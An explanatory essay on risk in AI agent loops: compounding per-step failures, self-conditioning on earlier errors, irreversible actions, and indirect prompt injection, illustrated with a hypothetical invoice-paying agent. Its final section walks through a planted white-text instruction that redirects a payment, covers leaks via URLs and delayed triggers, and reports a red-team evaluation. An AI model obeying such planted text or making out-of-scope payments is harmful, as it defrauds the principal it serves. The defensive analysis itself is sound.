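# How repeated model calls and tool results change where risk enters AI agents

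## How an agent's loop differs from a single model call

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task by taking actions, such as searching a database, editing a file or sending a payment. On its own, a language model only takes text as input and produces text as output. Other software turns part of that output into actions, collects the results and sends the whole record back to the model, sometimes hundreds of times for one task. Willison (2025), in *Designing agentic loops*, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

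Software engineers took up agents first. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its Claude models, found that software engineering made up nearly half of the actions sampled, while fields such as finance and customer service made up a few percent each at most. Paying suppliers is therefore a less typical job for an agent than fixing code, but it is easier to see what can go wrong with a payment.

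### One call, one answer

A model call is one request to a language model. Suppose a finance manager pastes a supplier's invoice and the matching purchase order into a chat window and asks whether the company should pay. The model replies that the quantities and prices agree and that the amount due is €1,840. The payment goes out only if the manager logs in to the bank and makes it. Before then, she can spot a misread figure, ask a colleague or close the window.

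Bad answers from a single model call do damage only when people act on them, and those people can read the whole answer first.

*Agent MechSuits* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting harmful behaviour in agents that operate a computer through typed commands, represents a single model call as a pair (x, a), where x is the input and a is the output. It also counts a model that makes one isolated lookup as a single-turn system. Having a tool is therefore not enough to make a model an agent under the paper's definition, because an agent must act repeatedly and adjust what it does to everything that has happened so far.

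### The loop

An agent wraps the same model call in a short program. The comments on the right name whoever controls each line.

```
 1  context = [standing_instructions, task]    # developer; principal
 2  for step in 1..max_steps:                  # harness
 3      output = model(context)                # model
 4      context.append(output)                 # harness
 5      if output has no tool calls:           # model
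 6          return output.text                 # harness
 7      for call in output.tool_calls:         # model
 8          if allowed(call):                  # harness
 9              result = execute(call)         # harness; outside world
10          else: result = "refused"           # harness
11          context.append(result)             # harness
12  return "step limit reached"                # harness
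```

The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It assembles the model's input, carries out actions and decides when to stop. The context is the text available to the model at a given moment. A tool call is an action that the model specifies and the harness carries out, and a tool result is what that action returns. A step is one pass through lines 3 to 11, and a run is all the steps from the instruction to the end of the task.

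The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. In this program, the principal writes the task on line 1 and is not involved again until the harness returns a final text, unless the harness is built to request approval at line 8.

The model chooses which tool calls to request, and it ends the run by requesting none. It never executes anything itself. A payment request, for example, is text containing the name of a payment tool, an amount and an account number. The model also has no record of the previous step except the context that the harness sends back to it.

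The developer decides how carefully the harness checks a request. In Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents, the harness checks each request against the tool's schema, a description of the fields the tool expects. A payment request with a well-formed amount and account number would pass this check no matter who owned the account. When a tool fails, the Strands harness adds the error to the context and calls the model again so the model can try another approach. Step limits are optional, and the harness checks them only at the top of the loop, after all the tool calls from the previous step have finished. An agent with a five-step limit that requests a payment in its fifth step will therefore make the payment before it stops.

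The pattern goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which had a language model alternate written reasoning with actions such as searching Wikipedia, and fed each result into the next round. *ReAct* capped runs at seven steps on one set of questions and five on another because more steps did not improve the results.

### A run as a sequence

Luo and colleagues give the loop a compact notation. Let x be the instructions at the start, a₁ the model's first action, o₁ the result of that action, and cₜ the context after step t. Then:

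```
c₀ = (x)
aₜ ~ P_model( · | cₜ₋₁ )
oₜ ~ P_world( · | cₜ₋₁, aₜ )
cₜ = (cₜ₋₁, aₜ, oₜ)

run = (x, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, ..., a_T, o_T)
```

The sign ~ means "is a random draw from", because a model can produce different outputs from the same input. The second line carries most of the meaning. Each action depends on the entire context before it, so a₅ depends on o₁ to o₄ as well as on x. Multiplying the steps together gives the probability of a whole run:

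```
P(run | x) = product over t of  P_model(aₜ | cₜ₋₁) × P_world(oₜ | cₜ₋₁, aₜ)
```

For a single call, the product has only one factor, P_model(a | x). A tester can learn how the model behaves on x by sending it x many times and reading the outputs. For a run, half the factors come from outside the model, and the contexts that matter arise only during the run. A tester can still try the model on contexts written in advance, but has to guess which ones will come up.

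The notation also slightly oversimplifies by making each result depend only on the context and the latest action. A real result also depends on the state of the world, and the context includes only what tools have already returned about that state. For example, whether a payment goes through depends on the account balance, which the agent may never have checked.

### The invoice agent

The finance manager now has an agent that can read the company's invoice mailbox, look up orders and supplier records, and send payments and emails. On Monday morning she types, "Pay this week's supplier invoices that match our orders." The table lists everything in the context after steps 1, 2 and 5.

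| Entry in the context | Who or what produced it | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions and list of tools | Developer | ● | ● | ● |
| x: the manager's instruction | Manager | ● | ● | ● |
| a₁: list unread messages | Model | ● | ● | ● |
| o₁: three messages, with senders and subject lines | Mail system, from senders' text | ● | ● | ● |
| a₂: open the first message | Model | | ● | ● |
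| o₂: a covering note and invoice 4417, for 40 lamps at €46, total €1,840, payable to an account ending 5531 | Supplier | | ● | ● |
| a₃: look up order 902 | Model | | | ● |
| o₃: 40 lamps at €46, all delivered | Order system | | | ● |
| a₄: a remark, "invoice 4417 matches order 902", and a request for the supplier's record | Model | | | ● |
| o₄: account on file ends 5531 | Supplier database | | | ● |
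| a₅: pay €1,840 to the account ending 5531 | Model | | | ● |
| o₅: confirmation with a reference number | Bank | | | ● |

This run has gone well, and two more invoices are waiting. Of the twelve entries in the context, the manager wrote one.

When she pasted an invoice into a chat window, she chose the document and could read it before sending it. Here the supplier's note arrives in step 2, after she has given her instruction and while she is doing something else. From step 3 onwards, the model receives her sentence and the supplier's sentences as parts of one text. Google's *Focus on Agents*, a guide to agent security, describes distinguishing the user's commands from untrusted material as a primary security challenge. Anyone who knows the mailbox address can add to what the model reads, including people who plant instructions for it there, an attack known as prompt injection.

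Actions also take effect before anyone reads an answer. The bank moves the money in step 5. The manager gets her first piece of text from the agent when the run ends, perhaps ten steps later, and by then the text is a report of what the agent has done. The steps differ a great deal in this respect. Listing messages and looking up orders leave nearly everything as it was, while a completed transfer is an irreversible action, one that nobody can undo after the harness has executed it. (The supplier may agree to send the money back, but that is a new payment and the supplier's decision.)

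Less obviously, the model's own output becomes its input. The remark in a₄, that the invoice matches the order, stays in the context for every later call. Suppose the order system had returned 40 lamps ordered and 30 delivered, and the model had overlooked the difference. The company would owe €1,380, and the remark would be wrong by €460. At step 5 the context would still contain the correct figures, so the model could catch the mistake, but it would also contain the model's unqualified claim that the invoice matches the order.

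Early evidence suggests that the loop can both cause errors and prevent them. Yao and colleagues read a sample of failed runs on question-answering tasks and attributed 47% of the failures to faulty reasoning, compared with 16% when the same model reasoned without taking actions. In one frequent pattern, the model got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. However, invented facts caused 56% of the failures without actions and none of those with them, because search results kept supplying real facts. Their model is four years old, so the rates will not carry over to current models, but the loop still feeds both mistakes and corrections back to the model.

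Finally, the effects of a step last after the step ends. After step 5 the bank balance is lower and the supplier has its money, and both stay that way if the harness crashes or the manager shuts it down. Sending a model the same question twice uses only a little extra computing time, but starting the same run twice can pay the supplier twice, because the second run begins with a fresh context that doesn't show invoice 4417 was already paid. The Python version of the Strands Agents kit partly addresses this by letting a developer label a request. If a second request with the same label arrives while the first is still running, it waits and receives the first one's result. This covers an accidental double click, but a manager who starts the run again on Tuesday needs some other protection, such as a payment record that the agent checks.

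### What one click can cover

Consent is a person's informed agreement to what the agent will do. Authorisation is the set of actions the agent is permitted to take, whether stated in words or built into software. Oversight means people or software watching, checking, interrupting and correcting a run.

When a model gives a single answer, there is little reason to separate agreeing to an action, permitting it and checking it. The manager reads that €1,840 is due to the account ending 5531, goes to the bank's website, checks the details and presses the button to pay. She knows what will happen, so her click shows that she agrees to the payment as well as permitting it. One click is enough because there is only one action, and all its details are settled before it happens.

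The manager starts the run when the context holds only instructions. The payee and amount in a₅ depend on o₂, o₃ and o₄, which do not exist yet, so she can authorise only a kind of action that fits a description, not a specific payment. In practice, the software often permits more than that description does. For example, the agent's bank login might allow transfers of up to €10,000 to any account, when she authorised only "this week's supplier invoices that match our orders". An action beyond what the principal authorised is an out-of-scope action, whether or not it causes harm. Paying a genuine invoice from last month would be one. Oversight can prevent such actions only during the run, when the manager may be doing other work because the agent was meant to free her time.

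Google recommends three controls that roughly correspond to these ideas: user approval for actions that change data or act on the user's behalf, minimal permissions, and logs of what the agent does. But approval amounts to consent only if the user understands what they are approving, and a log lets people examine a run but not interrupt it.

### How long agents run, and how independently

Published figures on the length of agents' work measure either the time a skilled person would need for the task or the time the agent itself ran. The two can differ widely, because an agent may finish a day of human work in an hour.

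METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. In February 2026 Anthropic cited a METR estimate of nearly five hours for its model Claude Opus 4.5. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. It adds that no model met the standard on work that calls for judgement.

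The same multiple on this scale can be a larger gain at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while above that range difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the older part of the trend somewhat less impressive, but affects the recent part less because it lies above 30 minutes.

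Figures from real work are much lower. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on coding agents inside the company, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. These figures suggest that agents have even odds of completing tasks that take a person perhaps two or three hours, less than a tenth of METR's working week. Success rates also vary widely by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise since March can't be attributed to improved ability alone.

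The gap widens when the standard is 80% success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares a benchmark-based estimate of 26.7 hours with in-house figures of about twelve minutes at OpenAI and about nine at Google, which are 133 and 177 times shorter. The exact ratios deserve little weight because the 26.7 hours is extrapolated from another index, not measured by METR. But Naam gives a plausible explanation for the direction of the gap, which is that benchmarks tend to use tasks a machine can mark right or wrong, while ordinary work is messier.

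Measured in elapsed time, most stretches of agent work are short. Anthropic timed its coding agent, Claude Code, from when it started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. These figures are nearly a year old and cover sessions with a person at the keyboard, so they probably understate how long agents work now.

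In the same study, people new to Claude Code let it act without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, which suggests that they had moved from approving actions in advance to stepping in when something looked wrong. Among actions that Anthropic's outside customers had its models take, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. That share fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. A Claude model made these classifications using only the information in each request. Because Anthropic could not link separate requests into runs, the share of runs that contain at least one irreversible action is unknown.

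## How small risks per step add up over a run

Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, but that figure doesn't determine what share of runs contain such an action. If every run had 100 actions, the share could range from 0.8%, if all the irreversible actions fell in a few runs that did nothing else, to 80%, if no run had more than one. Any figure for risk per step has the same limitation, and the usual formula for converting it into risk per run rests on a strong assumption.

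### Multiplying the chances

Suppose each step has the same small chance ε of a failure, such as paying the wrong account, and that a failure at one step makes failures at other steps neither more nor less likely. One step goes well with probability 1 − ε, two steps both go well with probability (1 − ε)², and N steps all go well with probability (1 − ε)^N. In the remaining cases there is at least one failure:

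```
P(at least one failure in N steps) = 1 − (1 − ε)^N
```

With ε at 5%, the chance is 48.7% after 13 steps and 51.2% after 14. With ε at 1%, it reaches 63% after 100 steps. (It doesn't reach 100%, because some runs fail two or three times while others never do.)

| Risk per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39% | 63% | 99% |
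| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% | nearly 100% |

If each of N steps has a small, independent chance ε of failing, the chance of at least one failure in the run is close to N × ε as long as N × ε is well below 1. The chance of at least one failure passes one half at roughly 0.69/ε steps.

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, apply the 5% case to a defence that stops 95% of attacks. Their N counts whole tasks, not model calls. If an attack reached the invoice agent every Monday, at least one would more likely than not succeed within fourteen weeks. They add that their calculation depends on the assumption of independence.

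### When failures cluster

Two agents with the same average failure rate per step can have very different failure rates per run. Invoice agent A has a 1% chance of failure at every step of every run. Agent B never fails in nine runs out of ten, but in the tenth, perhaps because a supplier sends blurred scans, it has a 10% chance of failure at each step. Both average 1% per step. Over 100 steps, 63% of A's runs contain a failure, compared with 10% of B's, because B is almost certain to fail in a run with blurred scans and never fails in the others.

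Both agents average one failure per run, so an auditor who counted failures per thousand steps could not tell them apart. But B's failures come about ten at a time, so fewer of its runs go wrong and each bad run does more damage. In general, if 1% of steps fail, the share of 100-step runs with at least one failure can be anywhere from 1% to 100%.

A version of the formula that needs no independence exists, and Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give it. Let λₜ be the chance of a failure at step t among runs that have had none so far. Then:

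```
P(no failure in N steps) = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) ... (1 − λ_N)
```

For agent A, λ is 1% at every step. For agent B, λ starts at 1% and falls to about 0.13% by step 21, because 88% of the blurred-scan runs have failed by then and are no longer counted. B seems to become more reliable over time, even though no individual run has changed.

Wu and colleagues point out that the original formula still gives a minimum if λ never drops below ε, whatever happened earlier in the run. Their own measurements don't fit that condition well. Against a baseline defence that checked each task separately, attackers succeeded in 2.9% of five-task episodes and 6.2% of both ten-task and twenty-task episodes. If failures had been independent and continued at the five-task rate, attackers would have succeeded in about 11% of twenty-task episodes. The plateau would be expected if most of the attacks could never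 have worked, though 6.2% is only about 30 episodes.

Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, tested independence more directly. They had 19 models do office-style jobs through simulated web services, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a reading. The models tried each subtask alone and also in chains of up to 20. They passed 93% of single subtasks. Multiplying the pass rates predicts that they would pass 41% of the 20-subtask chains, and they actually passed 74%. (Both figures leave out tasks that no model passed; with those included, the models passed 61%.)

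Part of the gap comes from the grading. Wan and colleagues check only the last subtask and the earlier ones on which it critically depends, and the typical successful run on a 20-subtask chain took 14 calls, so the effective N was below 20. But failures also clustered. In 169 failed runs the model did all the work correctly and then delivered a wrong or incomplete answer, and 167 of those runs came from two of the nine simulated environments. Failures also clustered across repeated attempts. If attempts were independent, a model that passes 88% of the time would pass five in a row about 53% of the time. For the strongest models, the rate of passing all five was only 2 to 4 percentage points below the rate for a single attempt, so they mostly failed the same tasks each time.

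The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It interprets the evidence as showing that long runs tend either to go well or to fail badly, and that researchers can't yet predict which. Agent B is a crude example of that pattern.

### Whether the risk changes during a run

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need for the task. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one task would have a 25% chance of finishing a task twice as long. To succeed 99% of the time, the agent would need tasks about one seventieth as long as its half-life.

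This fitted METR's early data reasonably well. In 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, and concluded that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". That would be reassuring, but Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that it doesn't follow. METR's curve compares short tasks with different, longer tasks. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, produces the same declining curve, just as agent B's rate falls without any run improving. A mixture of tasks whose failure rates rise could produce it too. (Ord had raised the possibility of such mixing in a footnote to the 2025 paper.)

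Zhao gave models the same steps inside a short task and a long one, both chains of simple arithmetic in which every answer feeds into the next. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. A model from another family showed a bigger drop with chains of 48 and 96 steps. The largest part of the effect seems to come from the longer list of numbers in the input.

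These small models answered in a single model call, so we can infer little about current agents from the size of the effect. Still, the failure rate varied even though the steps were identical. An agent's context grows with every tool result, so the failure rate a tester measures on short runs may be too low for the same steps in a long run.

### How earlier mistakes cause later ones

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the same formula and draw an optimistic conclusion from it. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, the longest task that it completes with probability s has about H steps, where:

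```
H = ln(s) / ln(p)
```

A model that gets each step right 98% of the time has an even chance of completing about 34 steps without an error. At 99% accuracy the number rises to about 69 steps, and at 99.9% to about 693. The improvement from 98% to 99% would be hard to notice on a test of short questions, but it doubles the length of task the model can complete at those odds.

The researchers then tested whether accuracy stays constant from turn to turn. To rule out bad planning and missing knowledge as causes of failure, they supplied both the plan and the knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, even Qwen3-32B,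 the best of this group, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs, and accuracy on individual turns fell as runs went on.

Accuracy might fall over a long run because the context grows, or because it contains the model's earlier mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct history, the largest models were still almost perfect. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell for both the largest models and the small ones. They call this effect self-conditioning, and suggest that it happens because models learn to continue a text in a likely way, and the likely continuation of a record full of errors is another error.

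The researchers planted the errors themselves, so harder problems cannot explain the result. The evidence for real agents is weaker. The same team read labelled failures on three agent benchmarks and judged that some resembled self-conditioning: 20% on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores in a text game).

Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. With an accuracy of at least 80%, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers at once and Claude-4 Sonnet 432, while DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, without reasoning, could add up no more than six.

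Later experiments suggest that reasoning reduces the problem without removing it. *Contextual Drag* (2026) showed reasoning models a failed attempt at a problem and then asked them to solve the problem themselves. They tended to make similar errors, even when the prompt labelled the attempt as incorrect. Frontier models also did worse, but their performance dropped less. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that, on a multiple-choice test, seven open-weight models often repeated wrong answers from their context, and did so more as the number of wrong answers grew.

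The findings may differ because the tasks differ. Sinha and colleagues noticed that their reasoning models didn't refer back to earlier answers at all, whereas a model that sees a failed attempt at the same problem can borrow from it. The invoice agent is probably closer to the second situation, because the payment depends on whether the invoice matches the order, and the agent has already remarked that it does. None of these experiments measured the effect in long agent runs with the models of late 2026, so its present size is uncertain.

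### Adding repair to the formula

So far every mistake has counted as a failure, but a tool result, such as a failed test or a rejected account number, can prompt the agent to correct a mistake. Reasoning also seems to help. In tests on single problems rather than agent runs, *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that reasoning models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on problems that reward step-by-step work, although ordinary models recovered slightly more often on one logic test.

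Let q be the chance of a mistake at each step, and ρ the share of mistakes that the agent repairs before they do harm. Only the unrepaired ones count, so q(1 − ρ) takes the place of ε:

```
P(at least one unrepaired mistake) = 1 − (1 − q(1 − ρ))^N
```

| Share of mistakes repaired | 5% mistakes per step, 14 steps | 1% mistakes per step, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 63% |
| 50% | 30% | 39% |
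| 90% | 6.8% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

An agent that repairs nine out of ten mistakes is left with as few as one that makes a tenth as many and repairs none. This is one reason an agent with mediocre accuracy per step can still finish long programming tasks, where repeated tests show what is broken.

In practice, a mistake usually sits in the context for a while before it has any effect. Wang and colleagues model this with three states: clean, contaminated and irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run returns to clean with probability r or fails irreversibly with probability b. With q at 3% and b at 5%, if the agent never repairs anything (r = 0), about 11% of runs avoid irreversible failure over 100 steps. If r is 25%, about 64% do. Repair is then five times as likely as failure at each contaminated step, which corresponds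 to a ρ of 83%. Wang and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration, and the real values of r and b are mostly unknown.

In one study, a Claude model read 95 failed runs, and its findings may help explain why agents don't repair their mistakes. The original mistake typically came 18% of the way into the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on that evidence. Some agents noticed that they were repeating themselves and changed their next action, but they kept the false belief that had caused the repetition and started repeating themselves again. No human has yet checked a sample of the model's judgements.

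All 95 runs had failed, so the sample leaves out every run in which an agent caught its mistake and recovered. The 88% figure therefore doesn't measure how often agents ignore evidence in general.

Repair also depends heavily on how easy a mistake is to notice. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment with deliberately faulty tools in which agents flagged 91% of explicit errors but only 59% of wrong values that looked plausible. If the invoice agent mistypes an account number, the bank will probably reject the payment, but if it pays a fraudster's genuine account, the bank returns an ordinary confirmation and nothing in the context suggests a problem. A single average for ρ hides this difference, and the mistakes that go unrepaired will mostly be the ones that are hard to notice.

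### Actions that nobody can undo

If the invoice agent overlooks ten undelivered lamps at step 3 but notices at step 4, the mistake costs nothing. By step 6 the payment has gone out, so an agent that notices then can only ask for the money back. For irreversible actions, ρ can include only repairs made before the action.

It therefore makes sense to count irreversible actions separately from steps. If a run contains M of them, and each has an independent chance δ of going ahead wrongly, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − δ)^M. With three payments and δ at 1%, that chance is 3%, however many lookups the run contains. If the run repeats every Monday for a year, it makes 156 payments, and the chance that at least one is wrong rises to 79%.

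Retrying is less helpful when failed attempts can't be discarded. The 19 models that Wan and colleagues tested scored between 85% and 92% when one success in five attempts was enough, but between 42% and 86% when all five had to succeed. The first measure suits a programmer who can throw away four bad drafts. Only the second makes sense for payments, because each attempt moves money. Retrying can also cause a failure. In UndoBench, another test that Wang and colleagues cite, simply retrying after a confirmation was lost duplicated the action in 53% of trials.

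There is little evidence on how often agents recover from such mistakes in time. None of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied had lasting effects on an outside system.

### Scores per action, per task and per run

If a seller reports that 99% of an agent's actions are safe, the finance manager still can't tell how many of her Monday runs will go wrong. A score per task is closer to what she needs, but it can still mislead because benchmarks usually give an agent one task per run, while the invoice agent may handle three invoices in one run. If it handles 97% of single invoices correctly and its errors are independent, it would get all three right about 91% of the time. The true figure could be higher if failures cluster in certain runs, or lower if the first two invoices clutter the context for the third.

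Testing whole runs and counting those with at least one failure that matters is more dependable, but it takes a lot of testing. If 300 independent runs that resemble real use all pass, a tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 1% per run. Those runs may contain 30,000 steps, but the tester can't claim a failure rate below 0.01% per step, because steps in the same run share a context and their failures often share a cause.

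Runs can also share causes. On their longest chains, Wan and colleagues had 55 runs per model, drawn from only eleven simulated environments. They calculated that treating the runs as independent would have made the uncertainty look about half as large as it was. Similarly, 300 test runs on invoices from the same ten suppliers give little evidence of how an agent will handle invoices from a new supplier.

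For the invoice agent, a tester would report both the share of runs in which at least one wrong payment leaves the account and the amount lost in those runs. Agent B would have few such runs but lose a lot of money in them.

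## Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

The failures in the previous section were mostly accidents, but prompt injection lets an outsider cause such failures deliberately. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues described the form that targets agents. They named it indirect prompt injection because the attacker's instructions reach the model through text its tools fetch, not through anything the attacker types to it. A year later, the AgentDojo benchmark gave researchers a common set of tasks for studying these attacks, such as handling email and bank payments, with malicious instructions planted in the tool results.

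### Why a tool result can act as an instruction

The manager's request and the supplier's text reach the model in one context. Developers often put special markers between the parts of a context, and they can train a model to give some parts more authority. But training doesn't guarantee that the model will always follow the markers.

In the earlier notation, nothing in P_model( · | c) lets the manager's instruction x set the goal while restricting the tool results in c to supplying facts. A language model receives both through the same channel. Databases solved a similar problem by receiving commands and data through separate channels, so a customer's name can't run as a command, no matter how someone spells it.

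Telling the model to ignore every request in outside text wouldn't work either, because an invoice is a request. The agent should act on "please pay €1,840 within 30 days" but not on a sentence asking it to email the supplier list somewhere, and it can only tell the two apart by using judgement.

In their survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) identify the basic failure between agents and tools as treating tool output as a trusted instruction. They add that outside text can steer an agent before it calls any tool. The context usually includes a description of each available tool, and a misleading description can influence which one the model picks.

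### From an invoice to a payment

Suppose the second message in the manager's mailbox comes from a fraudster who has copied a real supplier's letterhead and knows about a real order. The fraudster has added a sentence to the attached invoice, in white type on a white background, to tell any software reading the page that the supplier has changed banks and that the account on the invoice replaces the one on file.

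| Step | Tool call | Tool result | Effect of the planted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Open the second message | Invoice for 25 chairs at €90, total €2,250, payable to an account ending 7702 | Enters the context |
| 7 | Look up order 915 | 25 chairs at €90, all delivered | None, since the order matches |
| 8 | Request the supplier's record | Account on file ends 3318 | Gives the model a reason to dismiss the mismatch |
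| 9 | Pay €2,250 to the account ending 7702 | Confirmation from the bank | Has decided who gets the money |

Step 8 is the agent's chance to catch the fraud, because the two account numbers differ. A careful agent would stop and ask the manager. If the model accepts the planted explanation instead, nothing later in the loop is likely to stop the payment, because the request is well formed and below the bank login's €10,000 limit.

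The sentence arrived three steps before the payment, so a check of step 9 alone would show a normal-looking request with no trace of the fraudster. The model may also have written at step 8 that the supplier has changed banks, which would repeat the fraudster's claim in the model's own words. Both versions stay in the context while the agent handles the third invoice, and an agent that saves notes could carry them into later runs.

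A human clerk might also fall for a fraudulent letter about new bank details, but the fraudster can try the same text on many agents with almost no effort. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, which compromises every agent that summarises it.

### What makes an agent more exposed

If an agent reads n outside texts, a share a of them carry an attack, and each attack works with probability s, the expected number of successful attacks is n × a × s. Suppose the invoice agent reads 1,000 outside emails a year, one in a hundred carries an attack, and one attack in a hundred works. Successful attacks would then average one every ten years. If the agent also opened ten equally risky web pages for each email, they would average about one a year. These numbers are invented, and a is the hardest to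 estimate because attackers will write more often to agents that they know can pay.

How much a successful attack can achieve depends on the agent's tools and on the private data it can reach.

| What the agent can read | What it can do | What a planted instruction could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| One invoice the manager pasted in | Answer her | A wrong answer, which she reads before acting |
| The whole mailbox | Answer her | A misleading report on any message |
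| The mailbox and supplier records | Send emails | Supplier records in an outsider's hands |
| The mailbox and supplier records | Send emails and payments | The same, and money in an outsider's account |

Removing the email tool may not stop an agent from leaking data, because a tool that seems only to read can also send. Google points out that an agent can leak information by opening a web page, since the address it requests can contain the information, and that an image link in its answer can do the same. Google also warns that an attacker can plant an instruction that has no effect until the user mentions some unrelated word, which makes the harmful action hard to trace to its source.

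### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

In July 2026 the testing company Trajectory Labs measured how often such attacks work on coding agents that could also use a web browser. Anthropic commissioned the test, which compared its own Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex, and reported the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, kept them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if it led to an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as leaking sensitive data, committing financial fraud or phishing for passwords. Trajectory Labs tested each product in two permission modes. In Claude Code's auto mode, software screens tool results and a classifier can block the agent's actions. Claude Code's bypass mode lets the agent act without asking for permission. Codex's Auto-review and Full Access modes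 are the rough equivalents.

| Product and model | Permission mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5 | Auto mode | 0 of 720 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | Auto mode | 0 of 720 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0 of 720 |
| Claude Code, average of latest Claude models | Bypass | 0.09% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | Full Access | 19.03% |

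The two Codex figures correspond to 42 and 137 successes in 720 attempts. If the bypass average covers the same three Claude models, it corresponds to two successes in 2,160 attempts.

The test can't show much about what auto mode adds, because the Claude models hardly ever failed without it. The difference between two successful attacks and none could easily be chance. But Codex's safer mode clearly helped, cutting successful attacks by more than two thirds.

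Anthropic says the results measure the underlying models more than complete products. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both agents, which left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension. OpenAI's models did worse on browser tasks than on tasks where tools return text. The company has released a newer version of Auto-review that could change OpenAI's result.

Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that it left out of the comparison. The newer Claude models therefore probably faced an easier test than a real attacker's best effort. In *Your AI agent can be compromised*, the security company Gray Swan reran 2,679 successful attacks on 13 models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust of them, worked on every other model 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that had beaten weaker models barely worked on stronger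 ones. If Opus 4.7 is easier to fool than its successors, attacks tuned on it would probably fail against them fairly often.

It is less clear whether the tuning also skews the comparison with Codex. The attacks were developed on a Claude model, which if anything should have made them more effective against other Claude models, yet they worked far better on GPT-5.6 Sol. Tuning a separate set of attacks on each model would make the comparison fairer.

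### What zero in 720 rules out

As with the 300 passing runs in the previous section, zero successes only put a 95% upper limit on the true rate. That limit is the rate p at which a tester would see no successes 5% of the time, and it depends on the number of independent attempts:

```
720 independent attempts:   (1 − p)^720 = 0.05   →   p ≈ 0.4%
 72 independent attempts:   (1 − p)^72  = 0.05   →   p ≈ 4.1%
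```

The limit of 0.4% applies to these 72 scenarios and these attacks. The limit for scenarios that Trajectory Labs didn't write should be higher, because ten attempts at one scenario aren't independent. If all ten attempts at a scenario always ended the same way, they would count as one attempt, and the limit would be 4.1%.

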